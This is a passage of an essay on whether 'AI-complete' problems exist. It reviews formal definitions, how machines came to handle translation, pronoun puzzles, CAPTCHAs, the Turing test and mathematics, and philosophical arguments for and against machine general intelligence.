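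Yampolskiy defines a second oracle, "HumanAverage", which gives the average answer of all human minds. This helps with the reduction, because a convincing imitation of an ordinary person should solve the problems that ordinary people can solve. But the class then excludes most of medicine, law and mathematics. A machine that solved every problem in it might still not qualify as "Competent AGI" on Google DeepMind's scale, which compares machines with people who have the relevant skills.

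We could instead have the judge expect the best answer any human could give. The reduction then works for the whole class, but only because we have defined passing as solving every problem in the class. The test is nearly complete by construction, just as an exam that may include any question is at least as hard as each question.

Complexity theorists also have NP-complete problems of this kind. One is to decide whether a given checking program would accept at least one answer within a given number of steps, which covers every problem in NP almost by definition. It is still a useful starting point because theorists can reduce it to problems that look nothing like it, such as exam timetabling. Yampolskiy's reductions lead to less surprising problems. Question answering is already very close to the Turing test, and speech understanding, as Yampolskiy defines it, is question answering with sound.

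The definition of AI-complete has another technical problem, because it requires only that some polynomial-time reduction exists. Suppose AGI is possible and some program could solve every AI problem in polynomial time. That program could then serve as the reduction. To reduce medical diagnosis to noughts and crosses, it would work out the diagnosis itself without using the noughts-and-crosses player. Noughts and crosses would therefore be AI-complete, and so would chess.

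The same thing would happen in complexity theory if P and NP were the same class, since almost every problem in NP would then be NP-complete. Most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ, so this doesn't worry them much. But many people who talk about AI-complete problems expect AGI to be possible, and if they are right, Yampolskiy's definition may not separate hard AI problems from easy ones. We could repair the definition by requiring the reduction to be simple, like rewording a question or reading it aloud. Yampolskiy's own reductions meet this standard, though it is hard to say exactly which reductions count as simple.

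### Do the methods carry over?

Mathematicians had discussed a different definition five years earlier on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Chow (2007) started the discussion with a message titled *AI-completeness*, which proposed that a problem is AI-complete if the methods used to build a solver for it can also be used to build a solver for any problem requiring intelligence. The first solver need not be useful for anything else.

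Translation is not known to be AI-complete in Yampolskiy's sense, and Yampolskiy lists it only as a strong candidate. A perfect translator from English to French, given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", returns the same question in French. We can extract a few facts with carefully chosen sentences. To translate "The author of *Middlemarch* was my cousin", the system has to choose between the masculine *cousin* and the feminine *cousine*, and the right choice reveals that George Eliot was a woman. But nobody has shown how to get the answer to every question this way. Translation could easily be AI-complete in Chow's sense, if building a perfect translator required methods that would work for everything else. Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* raises a similar question about which problems would give us an intelligent machine as a by-product.

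Chow's definition also lets us show that a problem is not AI-complete. We know how to build a perfect player of noughts and crosses, but that doesn't help us build a machine that does original mathematics. Chow thought the same was true of Othello. A player who understands mobility (keeping many moves available while leaving the opponent few) can reach a winning position within five or six moves each against a player who doesn't. Yet programs had far surpassed people using only a few such ideas and a lot of computing power. The same seemed to be happening in chess, though Chow accepted that a team of grandmasters with days to consider each move might still win. Go programs were "still hopelessly bad" in 2007, but Chow guessed that no two-player strategy game that people can follow is AI-complete.

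Proving that a problem is AI-complete in this sense would be much harder than disproving it. One method that solves the problem but is useless for others would disprove the claim, while a proof would have to cover every method that might work, including those nobody has invented. Chow's positive examples, writing great novels and producing first-rate mathematics, were therefore guesses. Hirschorn, another participant, replied that mathematics good enough for a leading journal was demonstrably not AI-complete, and suggested the continuum hypothesis, a famous question about the sizes of infinite sets, as a better candidate.

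John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, considered AI-completeness a worthwhile idea "even though no-one has proved anything to be AI complete". He suggested a candidate, the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about "all" and "some", and a sentence is valid if it is true however we interpret its terms. "If all dogs bark and Rex is a dog, then Rex barks" is valid because it remains true if we replace dogs with planets and barking with singing. Mathematicians can express nearly all of mathematics in this language. McCarthy argued that if we could decide validity, and also find examples whenever a sentence says that something exists, we could solve any problem that can be stated in first-order logic. We would still have to state the problem, which is difficult for a task like writing a moving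 poem.

McCarthy acknowledged that validity is undecidable, so no program can give the right yes-or-no answer for every sentence. Joe Shipman, who had introduced Chow to the term, replied that the problem therefore looked AI-hard. Shipman wrote that it would be AI-complete only if a human version of Church's thesis, which says that people cannot compute anything a computer can't, were false. If that version is true, people cannot decide validity in general either, and the problem is beyond human intelligence. Yampolskiy later excluded programming from the AI-complete problems for much the same reason.

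Shipman also suggested some problems within human reach. One was translating any English text into Chinese well enough to match a top human translator before a panel of experts. Another was recognising letters in any typeface, however strange, in a text that might be gibberish, so that the reader can't rely on meaning to identify them. Shipman described Turing's imitation game as "practically the definition of AI-complete", which is also a fair description of its role in Yampolskiy's theory.

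Another participant, hendrik, proposed a game in which players take turns adding axioms to a formal system. A player wins by showing that the opponent's latest axiom is redundant or that the axioms now contradict each other. This game and McCarthy's candidate made Chow think that time mattered. People take years to write great novels or do first-rate mathematics, but trained people take only hours to play go or translate a text. People would probably play the axiom game poorly if they had to move quickly, and much better if a whole community could think about each move for years. If only slow, collective tasks are AI-complete, go is excluded. But Chow also found it half plausible that translating poetry or reading CAPTCHAs might qualify, and people do those quickly.

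The formal definitions also differ on how much time a human may take. Von Ahn and colleagues set no limit, and would count a problem even if a person needed hundreds of years to solve it. Turing's prediction was about five minutes of questioning. If the judge asks for a proof that would take a good mathematician three years, a human witness will fail to produce it in five minutes, and a machine may fail too and still pass the test.

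## What happened to the problems once called AI-complete?

Nobody has proved that any everyday problem is AI-complete, but researchers have built machines that do much of what people once thought would take general intelligence. We can learn more about AI-completeness from how each problem was solved than from the formal definitions.

### Translation

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his argument on a simple story. John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and almost any other language has separate words for the two. Readers choose the playpen without hesitation because they know roughly how big pens, playpens and toy boxes are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would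 enable a computer to do the same.

Colleagues usually asked why they couldn't just give the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he considered a fantasy because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do so.

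He was right that translators need to know about the world, but he didn't foresee that a machine could learn much of this knowledge, and how to draw simple inferences from it, by predicting text. LLMs interpret the toy box story correctly, although it is no longer much of a test, because it has been famous for decades and is almost certainly in their training data.

An annual translation competition provides better evidence. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators placed the human translations in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose LLM. The leading systems still had difficulty with unconventional writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender.

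For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) asked contributors for examples that a person could translate correctly but at least eight of ten systems could not. One was "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The models they quote chose a Czech word for female nurses, although holders of a men's record must be men. This is Bar-Hillel's problem again, because the clue comes from knowledge of athletics, not grammar. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 42% of the examples in the evaluation set. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary translation, since contributors chose the examples because machines failed them. The results also don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

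Zouhar and colleagues also gave a group of models the marking rules before they translated, and the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. Some rules revealed the answer, but the size of the rise suggests that the models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it unless the rules showed it was needed. When the models had to write their own rules first, they reached only 13%.

### Pronoun puzzles

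In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" refers to the trophy. If we change "large" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, first proposed a test made of such pairs in 2010, and published a fuller version with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. He called them Winograd schemas, after a similar example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to, so a program that always picks the nearer noun will be right only half the time. It seemed that a machine would need common sense about sizes and containers to do better.

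At the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun questions. In May 2019 a language model scored 72.5% on the main collection of schemas, and by November another had scored 90.1%. These two systems had learned from large amounts of text and then from many puzzles of the same kind. They could not hold a conversation, and hardly anyone called them general.

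Davis and Morgenstern later helped write a post-mortem, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). It concludes that the puzzles were easy for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately test common sense. The designers had assumed that a machine would have to solve them the way people do, but some puzzles contained unintended clues, and some answers may have leaked into the training text. When another team corrected for such problems, the models' performance dropped significantly.

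The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in a February 2011 email, predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for one narrow kind of ambiguity. Kocijan and colleagues also doubted that language models had reliable common sense, but they were judging much weaker models than today's.

### CAPTCHAs

Von Ahn and colleagues set out the theory of CAPTCHAs in 2003 and described a "win-win situation": either a puzzle would keep programs out, or someone would write a program that beat it and so solve a useful AI problem. They also showed that a website could widen even a small gap between the pass rates of people and programs by repeating the test. For example, a program that passes 10% of the time will pass twice in a row only 1% of the time.

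Repetition helps only while people are better than programs at the puzzles. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) solved 100% of the image puzzles in a Google system and found no significant difference between the number of puzzles that people and programs had to complete. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) passed 92.6% of 500 real sessions using free models on an ordinary laptop. The models solved only about half of the individual puzzles in a separate test, but one session can include several puzzles.

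Some newer puzzles are harder. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on ten kinds, including sliding a piece into place and clicking icons in a given order. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90% of the time on average and GPT-5.4 70%, but on the icon puzzles they succeeded only 56% and 25% of the time. Agents did worse on cluttered pages, and worse still when the test also checked how they had moved and clicked.

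Websites have meanwhile come to depend less on puzzles. Plesner and colleagues found evidence that Google's system relies heavily on cookies and browsing history, and so judges visitors largely by their past behaviour rather than their ability to recognise objects in images.

### The Turing test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-player version of the game. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The 284 participants were psychology students and paid online workers, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

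Some models received only the rules and some background information. Others also received a persona, which told them to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, writes very short messages and knows little about the world. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| Machine | Judges who took it for the human | Judges who identified the human correctly |
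|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Jones and Bergen required that judges do no better than chance, and GPT-4.5 with the persona easily met this standard. Turing had predicted only that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. Both models met that threshold even without the persona, about 25 years later than he predicted.

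Jones and Bergen have a good answer to the objection that the people who wrote the persona deserve the credit, which is that developers could train a model to behave this way without instructions. But the persona also affects what the result means, because it doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model more intelligent. Part of its effect was probably to hide knowledge, since judges were especially accurate when they picked a witness as human for not knowing something. The result confirms the flaw in Yampolskiy's first reduction, because the machine passed while playing someone who would have failed at most AI problems.

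The judges also made little use of their freedom to ask about anything. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Longer games with expert judges and prizes for correct answers would be a harder test.

### Programming and mathematics

Yampolskiy classed programming as AI-hard. In 2025, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* that OpenAI's system had solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. Contest problems are short, but models have also improved at longer work. The evaluation organisation METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Models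 that fail at half of such tasks would still need supervision.

In 2007, Chow accepted "for the sake of argument" that first-rate, original mathematics was AI-complete. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

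An earlier success came in September, when OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, though OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about the credit. Any reasonable definition of first-rate mathematics would include the Riemann hypothesis.

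Machines have not taken over all of a mathematician's job. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, although Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and neither proof tests whether a machine can do that. Another advantage of programming and mathematics is that a computer can often check the answer. A model can fail thousands of times in private, and developers can reward it for correct answers during training. Chow's other example was a great novel, and nobody can automatically check whether a novel is great.

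### Household robots and Moravec's paradox

Shapiro's list of AI-complete areas also included robotics, where progress has been much slower. Most children can clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen long before they can do algebra, but the task is still hard for a robot, which has to spot a glass behind a cereal packet and grip it firmly enough to lift it without breaking it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, while abstract reasoning is recent. We find walking easy because the brain does the difficult parts without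 our noticing.

Training data is another reason to expect AI to progress faster on language than on physical tasks. Developers can train LLMs on an enormous record of what people have written, but nobody has a comparable record of how hard people squeeze a glass. Robots also practise in real time, and they can break things when they make mistakes.

Some of the difficulty comes from hardware rather than intelligence. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it, a person was controlling it remotely, and it still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Since a person was already doing the thinking, the delay must have come from the robot's body and controls, and better reasoning alone would not have fixed it. Hardware may have improved in the year since.

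Moravec's paradox describes the order in which machines have acquired abilities, and there is no reason to think it sets a permanent limit. Pronoun puzzles and street photographs, which are easy for people, were also once hard for computers but no longer are.

### Were the problems ever equivalent to AGI?

Perhaps these problems never required general intelligence. If they had been equivalent in Yampolskiy's sense, a machine that solved one could have solved the others with little extra work. But the programs that solved the pronoun puzzles in 2019 could not have written a page of mathematics, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came seven years later. CAPTCHAs are an even clearer case, because programs that only recognise objects in pictures can beat many of them.

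A defender of AI-completeness could reply that researchers solved only weaker versions of these problems. This is largely true of the Turing test, where five minutes of small talk fell far short of the searching interrogation Turing imagined. It is partly true of translation. Bar-Hillel's standard was a machine as good as a qualified translator, with nobody correcting its work, and he warned that the last 20% of the job would take many times the effort of the first 80%. The reply fails for the Riemann hypothesis, since the machine proved the same statement that had defeated mathematicians since 1859.

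On a third view, the problems did require general intelligence, and solving them shows that machines now have it. The best evidence for this is that one kind of system solved most of them. Researchers used to write separate programs for translation, conversation and proving theorems, whereas a single LLM can now do all three. Even if such a system counts as AGI, its success at a task doesn't show that the task requires general intelligence. For example, people have general intelligence and can play noughts and crosses, but a simple program can play it too.

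Chow calls a problem AI-complete if the methods that solve it carry over to everything else, and this definition fits the history better than Yampolskiy's. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, in a 2017 paper and tested it mainly on translation. Engineers then trained transformers to predict text and later rewarded them for correct answers, and this method worked for conversation, programming and mathematics. The pronoun solvers of 2019 show why Chow distinguished the solver from the method, because they were narrow but were early products of the same method.

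Translation also offers some evidence that the hardest part of a problem may need general methods even if the rest doesn't. Lara, a dedicated translation system, passed about 2% of the difficult examples that Zouhar and colleagues collected, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model, passed 19%. Contributors hadn't seen either system's answers when they chose the examples, so the selection favoured neither. The comparison is still rough, since the two systems probably differ in size as well as purpose.

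None of this proves that translation or mathematics is AI-complete in Chow's sense. Someone could still find a narrow method for either, as people did for Chow's half-plausible candidate, reading CAPTCHAs. Household robotics is an obvious test of how widely these methods apply. Robotics companies are now training similar networks on recordings of robots' movements. If this training works as well for robots as it did for text, the case for Chow's idea will be much stronger.

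### When is it fair to move the goalposts?

People often stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it, a tendency researchers call the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. For example, Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

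Hofstadter was right to change his mind, even though it looks like an excuse. He had predicted that a machine chess champion would have other abilities, and Deep Blue could only play chess. A test is often a proxy for some wider ability. If a machine passes the test but clearly lacks that ability, the test was a bad proxy and we should replace it.

Moving the goalposts is unfair when the critic can't say what is missing. Someone who calls machine translation mere pattern-matching should be able to name something that a human translator can do and the machine can't. The sentence about the nurses is an example. The objection is also more credible if the critic raised it before machines succeeded. Hofstadter gave his warning about the pronoun puzzles eight years before machines beat them, so he didn't invent it afterwards.

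The Riemann hypothesis is different because it was never a proxy for general intelligence. A critic can still argue that proving it didn't take general intelligence, but should then name something that generally intelligent beings can do and the system that produced the proof can't.

Calling particular problems "AI-complete" led people to expect, wrongly, that the hardest problems would be solved together and that nobody would solve any of them without AGI. The idea is more useful for asking whether the method behind a new result would work on anything else. Engineers can also use it as a reminder that the last few errors in a narrow product may be the hardest to remove. For example, a translation program can handle millions of sentences about nurses before it is given one that depends on knowing that the competitors in the men's 100 metres are men.

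## Do philosophical arguments show that a machine could, or could not, have general intelligence?

Machines have solved many of the problems people once called AI-complete, but this doesn't show whether a machine could ever match people at everything. The main philosophical argument that one could starts from the brain, a physical object that already has general intelligence. Critics reply with arguments about mathematical logic, understanding and everyday skill.

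### The emulation argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the positive case in roughly these steps:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents us, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a system of parts that interact according to laws, as the parts of every organ other than the brain seem to do. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as the average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A nuclear war might prevent people from building such a system, or they might decide not to try.

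The third premise is nearly true by definition if we judge intelligence by behaviour. The first is easier to dispute. Someone who believes that a non-physical mind acts on the brain will reject it, because simulating the neurons would then leave out part of what controls a person. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness isn't physical, but sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour in a way that a machine couldn't copy. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

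Chalmers also gives an argument that doesn't involve copying a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument is weaker because evolution may have needed enormous luck. Our existence doesn't rule that out, since intelligence had to evolve for us to be here discussing the question.

### Can a computer simulate anything physical?

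The second premise assumes that a brain can be simulated. People often defend this by citing the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed independently in the 1930s. Even John Searle, a leading critic of AI, inferred from it that a computer could simulate the brain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains why this is a mistake. In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can do every calculation that such a person could do with pencil and paper by following exact instructions, without insight or ingenuity, as in long division. It applies to brains only if they also work by following such instructions.

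The physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle that does apply to physical objects. According to *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary digital computer could not do this even under Newtonian physics, because a program must start from a finite description. A pendulum, for example, can hang at any of a continuous range of angles, most of which have infinitely many decimal places. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could meet the standard, as far as we know from present physics.

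Deutsch regarded the principle, like the conservation of energy, as a claim about nature that evidence could overturn. A weaker version requires only that an ordinary computer can simulate any finite system as accurately as we like, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes even this as an open question. In 1981, for example, Pour-El and Richards showed that a wave obeying a standard equation can start in a state that a computer can calculate and then behave in a way that no computer can calculate. Nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible. *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* adds that nobody has shown how a finite observer could use any of the proposed exceptions to get answers.

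The emulation argument relies on a much weaker assumption than Deutsch's principle. People remain intelligent after a cup of coffee or with a slight fever, so their intelligence probably doesn't depend on extremely precise values of anything in the brain. A simulation would also only have to behave as intelligently as a particular person, not predict what that person will say.

Showing that machine intelligence is possible "in principle" leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know. An essay in The New Atlantis points out that someone would have to find out which physical properties of the brain a simulation can ignore. If it could ignore none, engineers would need equations and a starting state for about 10²⁶ particles, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026) say in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that nobody could obtain these. A simulation might also take far too long to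 run, and some researchers claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is similarly intractable.

The argument also doesn't show that any current method will work. LLMs are not copies of brains, and Chalmers saw emulation as one of several possible routes, along with machine learning and artificial evolution. He doubted that anyone would succeed by writing the program directly.

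### Three conclusions that people confuse

Critics of the emulation argument often disagree with each other even when they seem to agree. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer can simulate, while Searle thinks a computer could simulate the brain but would not understand anything as a result.

| Conclusion | Who might hold it | Could we still build AGI? |
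|---|---|---|
| No machine of any kind could behave as intelligently as a person | Someone who believes that a non-physical mind controls behaviour | No |
| No digital computer could, but another kind of machine might | Penrose | Yes, but not with ordinary computers |
| A machine could behave this way, but its program would not give it a mind | Searle | Yes, if we define AGI by ability |

Chalmers points out that if Penrose is right about the brain, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same quantum processes. In an earlier paper, *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), he separates three questions about what it takes to simulate human behaviour, to produce consciousness, and to explain consciousness. Each question has three possible answers, "computation", "physics beyond computation" or "more than physics", which makes 27 possible positions.

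### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel shows that minds are not machines. A formal system has a fixed set of starting assumptions and fixed rules for deriving further statements, and it is consistent if those rules never lead to a contradiction. Gödel proved in 1931 that for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement it can't prove.

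Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement that amounts to "This system cannot prove this statement." If the system could prove the statement, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict the statement. A consistent system therefore can't prove the statement, which means the statement is true.

Lucas argued that any machine that follows definite rules is a formal system in physical form. We could write down its built-in assumptions and operations, and the arithmetical truths it can produce would be the ones that the system can prove. Every such machine therefore has a Gödel statement that it can't produce as true, although we can see that it is true. Engineers could add this statement to the machine's assumptions, but they would then have a different machine with a new Gödel statement. Even a rule that adds all such statements automatically doesn't help, because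 the enlarged system has a Gödel statement too. Lucas concluded that no single machine can do everything a mind can do.

The weak point is the claim that we can see that the statement is true. We can see only that it is true if the system is consistent, and Chalmers notes that the machine can prove this too. To do better than a machine that models our minds, we would have to know that our reasoning is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if we are such machines, we should expect to be unable to prove ours.

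Lucas replies that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. An inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, but sane people don't assert just anything. He adds that we have to assume we are consistent in order to think at all. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out, we might need this assumption even if it is false. Lucas himself mentions a worrying precedent. People's natural ideas about sets seemed obviously right until logicians derived a contradiction from them.

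In 1967, Paul Benacerraf argued that we might be machines so complicated that we could never work out our own Gödel statement. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help, but their help wouldn't guarantee success with a system as complex as a brain.

People have similar blind spots, as Whiteley showed in 1962 with a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true if he is consistent, and everyone except Lucas can say so. This doesn't show that Lucas has a different kind of mind from everyone else.

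Penrose revived the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. One of his conclusions is that mathematicians don't rely on a procedure they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Chalmers accepts this but replies that they may rely on a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose (1996) finds this implausible because natural selection would have had to produce a very sophisticated mathematical algorithm in ancestors who had no use for it. But evolution may have produced a general ability to learn, which people later applied to mathematics.

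Penrose also has a cleverer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system, F, captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F must be sound. If I add the assumption "I am F", which is true if step 1 is, I get a larger system that is also sound.
3. The Gödel statement of the larger system must therefore be true.
4. The larger system can't prove this statement. But I have just worked out that it is true, using only my own reasoning and the assumption that I am F.
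5. This is a contradiction, so F doesn't capture my reasoning after all.

Chalmers thinks the mistake is to assume that I can be certain I am sound, meaning that I never believe anything false. This assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not I am a computer. Consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." If I believed it, it would be false, so I conclude that I don't believe it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so I now believe it, which makes it false. We should therefore give up the certainty, not the idea that a formal system could capture our reasoning.

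Penrose responds that his argument needs only statements that a particular computation will never stop. The paradoxical sentence isn't one of these. This deals with the paradox, but the argument still requires certainty that human methods of proof, once people have corrected their slips, are never wrong about such statements.

Gödel concluded more cautiously that either no machine can capture the mind's mathematical powers, or some mathematical questions can never be settled by any proof. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, showed that this either-or statement is provable in a formal system suited to studying Penrose's argument.

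Even if Lucas and Penrose are right, their arguments matter little for AGI as most people define it. Penrose writes about what mathematicians could see in principle, after correcting all their errors. Definitions of AGI usually compare machines with real people, few of whom can follow Gödel's proof. Lucas calls the question he says machines can't answer "niggling", and accepts that they may one day outdo us in nearly every respect.

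Lucas even allows that a sufficiently complicated artefact might answer Gödel's question correctly. He would then say that it was no longer a machine and that its builders had created a mind, though they would presumably call it AGI.

### The Chinese room

Searle's objection is about whether running a program can give a machine understanding, not about what the machine can achieve. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters in the rulebook, copies out the characters it specifies and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that the answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but the person still understands no Chinese.

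A computer running a program does the same thing, because it handles symbols according to their form. The person in the room has everything the program could provide and still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking". He still holds that machines can think, because he considers the brain a machine, and he argues that an artificial one could think if it had the same causal powers as the brain. Searle also says that the details of the program are irrelevant, so his argument applies to LLMs as much as to the programs of 1980.

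According to the systems reply, the person is only one part of a larger system, and perhaps the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, understands Chinese even though the person doesn't. Similarly, a brain can understand Chinese even though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work mentally and leave the room. He argued that the person would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

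Defenders of the systems reply can say that this person's brain would now be running two systems, and that the English-speaking one can't tell what the other understands. They can also question our intuition about the story, in which we picture someone flicking through a book. An LLM with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word, which would take someone doing one per second over 6,000 years. We have no experience of anything like this, so our feeling that nothing in the room understands may not be reliable.

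Proponents of the robot reply agree that the room lacks understanding, but they think this is because it is isolated from the world. If we put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for "hamburger" would be connected to actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the person inside wouldn't even know that they came from a camera. This is true, but Searle assumes that the person has to know about the connection. If words get their meaning from their connection to the world, that connection may be enough.

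Philosophers still disagree about the Chinese room. But if we define AGI by what a machine can do, the argument can't show that AGI is impossible, because it starts from the assumption that the room performs perfectly. Chalmers avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. He observes that machines that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

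People who say that an LLM "doesn't really understand" may be predicting that it will make mistakes that someone who understood would avoid, a prediction we can test. Or they may mean, like Searle, that it would lack understanding even if it never made a mistake, and no test of performance could prove them right or wrong.

### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that machines would perform badly. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, many AI researchers were trying to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that this approach leaves out most of what makes people competent. An experienced driver, for example, doesn't consult rules about when to brake. Dreyfus believed that people have a feel for situations because they have bodies and needs and grew up among other people, and that this shared background can't be stated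 as a list of rules.

The hardest thing to state is what is relevant. Suppose we give a robot waiter the rule "If a guest's glass is empty, offer more wine." We soon have to add exceptions for children, for drivers and for when the fire alarm is ringing. Some exceptions need their own exceptions, because a guest who drove to the restaurant may be taking a taxi home. We could add a rule for deciding which rules are relevant, but then we would need another for deciding when to apply that one. A human waiter reacts to the alarm without searching through everything they know, because they already care about not being burned.

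Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of handwritten rules. Bar-Hillel had raised a similar problem for translation programs. In 1984, Douglas Lenat nevertheless began the Cyc project, whose staff spent decades entering common-sense facts and rules by hand. The project never gave a machine the common sense of an ordinary adult.

The argument is much weaker against systems that learn. A computer running an LLM follows exact rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not about wine or fire alarms. Engineers didn't have to state the background, because the network learned much of it from examples. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus himself allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works without explicit symbols and rules, as neural networks do.

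Dreyfus later argued that even a neural network would generalise as people do only if it had similar needs and a similar body. There is some evidence for this. The translation models that Zouhar and colleagues tested often failed to apply relevant knowledge they seemed to have. Household robots also remain far behind chatbots.

But LLMs without bodies have learned a great deal that Dreyfus thought would require a body. They can work out which kind of pen would hold a toy box, and GPT-6 Astra quickly learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. If the rest does require a body, engineers can put a learning system in a robot, and Dreyfus's argument doesn't show that this would fail.

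## Has anyone proved that AGI cannot be built by machine learning?

Nobody has proved this, but two groups of researchers have tried. The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that they have formally proved that creating human-like minds by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time and data. Landgrebe and Smith go further, arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible by any method. Both arguments cover systems that learn from examples, to which Dreyfus's objections to handwritten rules mostly don't apply.

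### Dr Ingenia's task

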